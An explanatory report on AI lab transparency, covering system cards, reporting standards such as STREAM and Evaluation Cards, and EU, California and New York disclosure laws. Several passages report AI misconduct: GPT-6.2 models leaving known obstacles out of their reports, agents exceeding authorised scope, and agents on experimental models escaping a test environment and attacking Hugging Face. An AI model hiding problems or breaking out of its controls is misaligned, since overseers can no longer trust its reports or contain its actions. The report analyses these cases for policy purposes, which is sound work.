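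*MÖVE* gives OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models 31 points out of 42, or 74%, while OpenAI scored 35% on the Transparency Index for o3. Google's Gemma and Gemini models show a similar difference. The two assessments use different questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but labs may well disclose more about the models they give away than about the ones they sell.

Companies that release their models' weights aren't always more transparent. On the Transparency Index, the five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known open-weight developers, averaged 30, so the open-weight group's lead comes entirely from the other two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs.

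### Late, thin and very long system cards

Several labs released important models in 2025 without safety documents:

| Model | Release | Safety document | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card about three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Short model card on 20 August | xAI's safety adviser said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities |

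Google's explanation was weak because the public could already use the model. If it was safe enough to release, Google presumably had test results it could have published. The word "experimental" described Google's plans for the product and didn't change how people could misuse the model.

OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because the model was less capable than the company's best reasoning models and so was unlikely to create a new kind of danger. But OpenAI made that judgement itself. Without a card, outsiders couldn't check whether the model had become worse in some respect, such as how often it complied with harmful requests.

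xAI's defence was that it had done the tests, which is different from showing the results. For six weeks, nobody outside the company could tell what it had tested or how Grok 4 had done. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, report that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

By 2026 the leading labs' documents had become so long that few people could read them all. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model cards and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each. The whole collection averaged only about 21,600, so it must include much shorter cards. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

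Labs seem to be more open about risks than about size or data, so even a long card can omit basic facts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's November card, and nearly all of the sections he discusses cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment. He notes that OpenAI reported the models were weaker at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) before it adjusted them. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

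Safety tests have the same comparison problems as other benchmarks. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that it had generated to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models do badly, so the test exaggerates Astra's improvement. OpenAI explains this and warns that the older models' scores don't represent normal use. Half of the prompts were generated by an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. The card also gives a 95% confidence interval for each score, unlike OpenAI's launch table.

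OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to the card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. It published no such list for the score changes in its announcement. Also on 22 September, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's card as an appendix, so a reader looking for a separate card for either model could easily think there isn't one.

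A longer report doesn't settle how much its safety results mean. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but readers can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass. To judge that, they would need to know how similar the training tasks were to the test, so secrecy about training also makes the safety results less informative.

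### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The main reasons labs give for withholding information are competition, misuse and copying by rivals. Each is a good reason to withhold some facts but a poor reason to withhold others.

The competition argument is strongest for details of the architecture and training method, because a rival could use them directly. Google also applies it to compute, and told the Transparency Index that the number of operations, together with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach. The formula for compute partly supports this, since anyone who knows two of the three quantities (operations, parameters and training tokens) can calculate the third. But a lab that published only the number of operations would not reveal the other two. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations could involve a trillion parameters and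 10 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity measurements also weakens Google's case. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought shared safety standards were more urgent. Perplexity figures are arguably more revealing than a compute figure, because they show how good the results were and not just how much computing the lab used. Publishing them may put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but the company evidently considered that acceptable.

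Competition is a poor reason to hide the overlap between training data and test questions. Reporting that 3% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data wouldn't help a rival build anything. But it could make the lab's score look worse, and the lab would look less trustworthy than rivals that didn't report their overlap.

The misuse argument applies best to parts of the safety tests. A lab shouldn't publish working jailbreaks or correct answers to questions about making pathogens, but it can still publish the number of questions, the score and the margin of error. The argument doesn't fit size or compute, since someone who wants to misuse a model gains nothing from knowing its parameter count. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft, even though that seems a more serious security risk than disclosing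 size or compute.

Google also worries that attackers who know its data sources could plant harmful text in them. This is plausible for obscure websites that anyone can edit. A lab could reduce the risk by naming only the large publishers and archives, whose contents outsiders can't easily change.

The risk that rivals will copy a model is a good reason to keep its weights private, but a poor reason to withhold its size. Rivals can copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They need many answers, and preferably the model's full reasoning, but they don't need its parameter count. The protections against distillation that OpenAI strengthened for GPT-6.2 address this threat much more directly than withholding the model's size does.

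Labs also withhold details because they fear lawsuits, though they seldom say so. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing risk results could make a company easier to sue if its model later harms someone. For training data, fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the secrecy than fear of competitors does, because labs are vague even about ordinary websites that every rival can crawl.

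Labs' explanations for withholding information are often too general to check. Anthropic gave the Index the same sentence about competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its 30 refusals. Its explanation about compute, for example, is specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

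## What do model cards and reporting standards ask for?

The original model card has no field for comparisons with other developers' models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the card mainly to show whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Commercial systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Standards from 2025 and 2026 call for much more information about comparisons, but outsiders can check only some of it.

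### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues suggested a card of one or two pages with nine sections:

| Section | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence and contact address |
| Intended use | Intended tasks and users, and unsuitable uses |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
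| Metrics | Measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and the method for estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise a basic description |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals if possible |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and measures to reduce them |
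| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests to run |

The guidance for model cards covers comparisons only briefly. Developers should give the model's version, partly to help readers compare models, and they can recommend another model for a task that theirs doesn't suit. Reading two models' cards helps buyers choose between them only if both developers ran the same tests in the same way, but each developer picks its own datasets and measures.

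The paper includes two sample cards. One covers software that detects smiles in photographs, and shows that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other does compare two models, but they are versions 1 and 5 of the same software for detecting toxic comments.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to "prevent misleading representations of model results (whether intended or unintended)", and they also recommended outside audits.

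### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Datasheets for Datasets, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes documenting datasets much as model cards document models. It asks dataset creators to explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected and processed the data, and to list known errors. A benchmark is also a dataset, so a good datasheet could show how the benchmark's creators checked the answers, but it wouldn't show how any model scored.

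FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed in the same year, cover a whole AI service. They were inspired by manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) says FactSheets aim to document risk and compliance, while model cards aim to put a model's performance in context. Neither goal requires reporting a competitor's scores.

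AI labs later expanded the model card into the system card, but they don't share a template for it. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Some concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards are PDFs or web pages, and very few have a structure that software can read. Anyone comparing two labs' cards therefore has to look for matching numbers by hand, and there may not be any.

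### How developers fill in model cards

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to look for keywords from each section:

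| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections in model cards, or about 4% of all cards. Their software may have missed results in unusual places, but the share of cards with results is probably still small.

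Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card makes a model more popular. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the change in weekly downloads over the following three weeks with the change for 92 similar models without new cards. Downloads of the 42 models increased moderately relative to the others, so developers may have a selfish reason to write better cards.

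Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models on the site, with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had one by January 2026. But the quality of the cards varied widely, and Google's and Meta's mentioned safety terms more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

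Newer audits disagree about how complete the cards are. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to turn 97,940 models' pages into machine-readable lists of their components, and found that an average of 19.5% of the model-card fields had any content. The sample of 100 cards probably contained better-known models, and software can miss information that a person would find. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that cards covered technical facts well but covered governance, including notes on uncertainty, poorly.

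Many of the models on Hugging Face are small projects by individuals, so these rates don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic fill in their cards. The Transparency Index covers the big companies, but it scores each company's disclosures as a whole rather than test by test.

### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a lab should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

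- the threat that the test is about
- how its creators built and scored it
- how the testers got the model to perform at its best
- the results
- the human or other baseline
- the conclusions

Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For uncertainty, for example, a lab must give a confidence interval or standard error to get half a point, and must also state how many times it ran the test to get the full point.

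All the information has to be in the lab's own report. If a benchmark's creators published human scores but the lab leaves them out of its report, the lab gets no credit for them. The lab can withhold dangerous details without losing points if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body.

McCaslin and colleagues cite Chan's finding that labs have compared new models with rivals' outdated scores, and they worry that the same could happen in safety reports. However, STREAM has no criterion that would prevent this, and its baselines are mainly human experts. A lab without a human baseline must explain why and give another comparison point, which could be an old model. Comparing models with human experts makes sense for safety, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if a rival's model is better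 at it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports that labs published before the standard existed. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

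The labs could improve a lot by copying each other. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met. (The total is 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives.) On one virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. No report included a sample question or a full account of how the lab prompted the model.

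The same virology test shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. After the o3 report came out, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version probably hid real progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI did state which version it used.

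Reed and colleagues chose labs that were already among the most open about these tests, so the industry as a whole probably does worse. The researchers all worked on STREAM too, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before publishing.

### Evaluation Cards

The most ambitious recent proposal is *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026. Its researchers took 730 recommendations from 52 papers about AI testing and combined them into a framework with five parts:

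- Design: the purpose of the test, what it measures and how well.
- Before execution: scoring rules, trial runs, and checks for test questions in the training data.
- Execution: records of the settings, and of any changes during the test.
- Lifecycle: access to data and code, and plans for maintenance.
- Reporting and publication: results, comparisons, costs and instructions for repeating the test.

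The last part of the framework contains the requirements that release announcements most often fail to meet. A lab should explain which choices of dataset, prompt, scoring and access make its comparison fair. It should account for uncertainty when claiming that one model beats another, and consider whether different models or settings would change the ranking. It should give people a way to report errors and publish corrections. It should also say whether it tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results.

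The researchers built a website that collects published results and flags missing information. When the paper was written, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, usually the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Labs seemed to report fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the labs' entries included none of these settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6%. But the website relies on leaderboards, databases and user contributions, so it may have missed settings that a lab disclosed in a footnote or a system card.

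Another headline finding is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, or 3 of 28 fields. This mostly reflects the limited coverage of a separate project that writes benchmark descriptions automatically. Many of the fields come from that project, which had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. In the paper's example of GPT-5, benchmarks with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The creators of the benchmarks without one may still have documented them well.

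The disagreements between sources are more useful to a reader of announcements. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For the model QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, three sources gave 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0%. A lab that copied the lowest figure into its table would be quoting a real published score. (Some smaller gaps may be chance, because the website uses the same threshold for every benchmark, whatever its size.)

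The EvalEval Coalition's current web page, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of results leave out at least one setting. That doesn't necessarily mean labs have improved since June, because the collection has grown and the definition may have changed.

The website collects much less than the framework asks for. A margin of error is optional, and the website has no field for a lab's corrections. It has a field for a link to a plan published before the test, but that field was empty for every benchmark. The researchers left out most information that labs don't normally publish, because they thought long forms had discouraged people from using earlier standards.

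Other recent proposals cover some of the same topics. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry and several government AI institutes, recommends specifying the model's configuration and reporting uncertainty. NAAIMES (2026), a network of such institutes, has published advice for outsiders who run existing automated tests. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* proposes a "Fairness Card" that would record refusals, variation between runs and the versions used in each comparison. Those fields would be just as useful for reporting coding scores.

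### What can an outsider check?

The table compares model cards, STREAM and both forms of Evaluation Cards on five requirements for a fair comparison. A requirement is easier to enforce if people outside the lab can tell whether the lab has met it.

| Requirement | Model card | STREAM | Evaluation Cards framework | Evaluation Cards website | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named comparison versions | Only for the developer's own model | For models the lab tested | Yes, in the records of each run | Model name, with the version if the source gives it | Yes |
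| Same settings | No | Lab must disclose settings, but they needn't match | Lab must explain what makes the comparison fair | Flags some differences | Partly, by repeating the test |
| All benchmarks run | Only the reasons for choosing the reported ones | Only major variations of a reported test | Lab must address the risk of unreported results | Optional link to an advance plan | No, without the lab's records |
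| Uncertainty | If possible | Yes | Yes, including for comparisons | Optional | Mostly |
| Corrections | Contact address only | No | Yes | No field for the lab's corrections | Partly, from archived copies |

Model versions are the easiest detail to check. A reader can see whether a column in a comparison table has an exact model name and date, and can look up whether the rival was selling a newer model at the time.

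An outsider can check whether the lab has reported the effort level, tools and number of attempts for each model, and whether these settings match. To confirm that the lab used those settings, the outsider would have to repeat the test, which is impossible with a private benchmark. A lab that copies a rival's score may not know the settings behind it, but it can write "unknown" so that readers don't assume the settings match.

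Readers can check some reported uncertainties with simple arithmetic. Suppose a lab reports 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the interval should be about plus or minus 8 points. The lab has either made a mistake or left out the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

Archived pages can show that a score changed, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, but not why. A dated list of corrections would let anyone check whether each change was recorded and explained. The Evaluation Cards website handles its own data this way. Users can report a wrong number along with a source, and the EvalEval Coalition keeps a record of the versions.

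Readers can't tell from an announcement whether a lab ran other benchmarks and left them out. STREAM partly addresses this by requiring labs either to report major variations of a test or to state that they didn't run any. A lab that hid all of its variations would have to make a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. But a lab could still report one variation and hide the rest, and the rule doesn't cover benchmarks that a lab leaves out entirely.

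*Evaluation Cards* mentions a stronger method. Before testing, a lab lists every benchmark it plans to run and publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the list that would change if anyone altered it. At launch, the lab publishes the list. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed, and look for benchmarks without a score. A lab could still cheat by running the tests first and listing only the benchmarks it won, so someone would need access to the lab's records to rule this out.

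### Do checklists just produce form-filling?

Developers sometimes fill in model card sections with generic text. Liang and colleagues found that 84.8% of the environmental-impact sections on Hugging Face were word-for-word text from tools that generate part of the card automatically. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. Such a warning can protect the developer without identifying what the model gets wrong.

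A standard can also be too vague to require much. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied forensic laboratories' audits of software that interprets DNA evidence. The laboratories followed a standard that required them to document their audits but only encouraged them to make the documents useful to outsiders. Many reports described the test samples vaguely and left out the data needed to verify the conclusions. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) similarly requires a model card to have an open licence but only recommends that it cover the model's evaluation and risks.

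McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with specific questions. For example, they ask whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. Such a question is harder to answer with standard text, and a false answer is easier to expose. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that grading the reports took some subjective judgement. Two people usually graded each test separately, then a third met with them to settle disagreements.

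The form-filling objection is much stronger for explanations than for facts. If a standard asks why a comparison is fair, as *Evaluation Cards* does, a lab can write that it followed industry practice and reuse the sentence for years. It can't do that with a version number, a token limit or a count of test runs. Software can often record these facts during the test, which makes automatic form-filling an advantage. Liang and colleagues welcomed the automatically generated environmental sections because the tools that wrote them also tracked the models' carbon emissions.

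STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported, so a lab could get full marks for a badly designed one if it described the design openly. *Evaluation Cards* warns that labs may present a high completeness score as proof of quality, so its website gives no grades or pass marks.

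## Which disclosure duties can be enforced?

Regulators can now punish a lab that skips a safety report or refuses to describe its training data, but none of the new AI laws requires a fair benchmark comparison. If a misleading benchmark table breaks any law, it is probably an older one on advertising or securities.

Three laws set the main duties for a model's release:

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
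|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| For the public | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report with each release | Much the same as California |
| For regulators | Technical documentation, on request | Risks from internal use, and serious incidents | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
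| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 requires labs to give different information to different audiences. The public gets only the training-data summary, which is the form OpenAI used to describe GPT-6 Astra's data. Developers who build products on a model get the items in Annex XII, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and licence. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, can ask for the longer list in Annex XI, which includes training compute, energy use and test results.

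The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models have to document how they evaluated them and what they found. The AI Office could therefore ask for benchmark results that a lab left out of its announcement, which no outsider could do before. But the Office is concerned with safety and has to protect trade secrets, so readers of the announcement might never see those results.

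Most labs follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its July 2025 documentation form lists the required items and marks who may see each one. The AI Office can get the exact number of parameters, while developers who use the model get a range. The Code encourages labs to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 53 still binds both companies.

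Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and other developers, unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to publish the training-data summary.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus" amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, and the proposal did not change Article 53's dates.

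The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act has no similar ban on misleading the public about a model's scores.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses.

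A large developer must also include in its report summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its own safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report, so the law made part of a voluntary document mandatory.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't require a lab to publish coding scores, parameter counts or training compute.

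Outsiders can't always tell whether the law covers a model, because labs rarely publish the compute figure that decides it. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. Falsely claiming the top score on a coding test wouldn't break these rules, but calling a model useless for making pathogens after hiding a test that showed the opposite probably would.

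OpenAI's report that Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases on one test is harder to classify. Exceeding a user's instructions is a mild form of escaping control, but a court might not connect it with an incident as large as the law describes. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

The law doesn't require labs to put bad results where most people will see them. 极客公园 reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed obstacles such as missing files at a rate of 22.28%, up from 11.09% for its predecessor. Even if SB 53 required OpenAI to disclose that figure, the company could comply by publishing it in the system card and leaving it out of the announcement.

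Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only against a large developer. A smaller developer must publish the basic report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

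Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. It applies to systems released since 2022 and has no revenue threshold.

### New York and the White House

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53, including its requirements for a safety framework and a release report. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature had approved maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut both maximums by the same factor as California cut its own.

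The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No model released in 2026 had to comply with it at launch.

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

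A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, but it could still face legal action because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken public promises as a form of deception. How useful the audits will be to readers of announcements depends on what the auditors examine and whether anyone publishes their findings. An auditor who checks only a lab's security and safety procedures will have no reason to look at its comparison tables.

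### Enforcement so far

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It cited the model's system card as evidence that it had followed its process.

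OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework. SB 53 makes a lab's framework binding, but the lab writes the framework, so it can word its commitments vaguely enough to dispute later what they require.

The law then didn't cover a much more serious event in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that according to the state, the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly analysis lists this as another late change, which limited some categories of incident to those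 that cause harm.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

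Attorneys general used general consumer law instead. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several of them told OpenAI in August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that allows public officials to stop a public nuisance.

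The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public, mainly by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's assurances were about safety during development, so the case isn't a test of benchmark claims.

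System cards could still matter, because they are one place where labs describe their safeguards. SB 53 could also play a part. The first page doesn't mention it, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over violations of other laws. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, so the total could be large for a company with OpenAI's audience.

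Florida's case is closer to a dispute about performance. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. Most allegations concern harm to users, but the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of downplaying ChatGPT's errors. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events.

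That figure covers several chatbots, so it is weak evidence about any one OpenAI model. But if Florida wins on this point, general claims of reliability will become riskier for every lab. The Daily Journal reports a smaller private case in which a business owner is suing OpenAI under California and Colorado consumer law over legal guidance from ChatGPT.

### Would a biased table break US advertising law?

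Under US federal law, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out an important fact. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. It has encouraged comparisons with named competitors since 1979, provided they are truthful and clear.

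Regulators have already applied these principles to figures and rankings for AI products:

| Case | The company's claim | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Its medical AI had fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 | The figures were probably inaccurate | Settlement without a fine, in which Pieces denied wrongdoing |
| FTC and IntelliVision, 2024 | Its face recognition was among the most accurate on the market | It wasn't in the top 100 in a US government test | Ban on accuracy claims without reliable tests |
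| FTC and Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent tests found 53% on general text | Ban on accuracy claims without reliable evidence |

Workado's case is the closest to a benchmark dispute. The FTC alleged that Workado trained its detector only on academic text but sold it for all kinds of text, so a high score in one setting misled customers who would use the product in another. Similarly, a lab might advertise a score from a harness that customers can't use. Texas also required Pieces to disclose how it defined and calculated any such figure in future, which is roughly what a good benchmark footnote does.

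These companies were small, and each made a claim that an outside test contradicted. None of the cases was about a company leaving out rivals or benchmarks. The consequences were mild because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, the FTC gets an order against the company and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

Rivals have a stronger legal option in the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over false or misleading advertising that hurts their business. If an advertisement relies on a test, a rival can win by showing that the test doesn't support the claim. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over grass seed, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, a boast too vague to be false. But it allowed a challenge to the seller's specific, test-based claims about how slowly the grass grew.

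By that standard, "the world's most intelligent model" is probably puffery on its own. But OpenAI followed it with nine tables of scores. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", an appeals court decided in 2000 that specific comparisons had turned the boast into a misleading factual claim. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. A rival lab would have the same difficulty, since there is little evidence of how comparison tables affect buyers.

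The ARC-AGI-3 row would probably be the best one to challenge in OpenAI's Astra table, because the footnote doesn't explain that the other models ran in a different harness. Anthropic could argue that the row exaggerates Astra's lead over Opus 5. OpenAI could answer that each number is correct and that it mentioned the changed settings. Astra would still have led under the standard harness, so Anthropic would have to show that customers cared about the size of the lead.

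The GPT-6.2 Astra announcement would be harder to attack, because OpenAI included Gemini 4 Carbon in the chart even though it didn't discuss that model in the text. OpenAI also had no general duty to mention tests where its model did worse. 极客公园 points out that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis coding index, the same as its predecessor and below Gemini 4 Carbon (55), Fable 5.2 (58) and Opus 5.5 (58). Omitting that result would be a problem only if OpenAI claimed to lead in coding generally.

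A lab might also argue that its table is science rather than advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies complained that a journal article favouring a competitor's drug had left out relevant data. The court rejected the claim because the article addressed an unsettled scientific question and other researchers could dispute its conclusions in print. The argument should be weaker for a company blog post, which has no peer review and often gives prices.

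Labs may have practical reasons not to sue each other. A lawsuit would let the defendant demand the suing lab's internal test records, and most labs have published comparisons they would rather not defend in court.

### The EU's stricter test for comparisons

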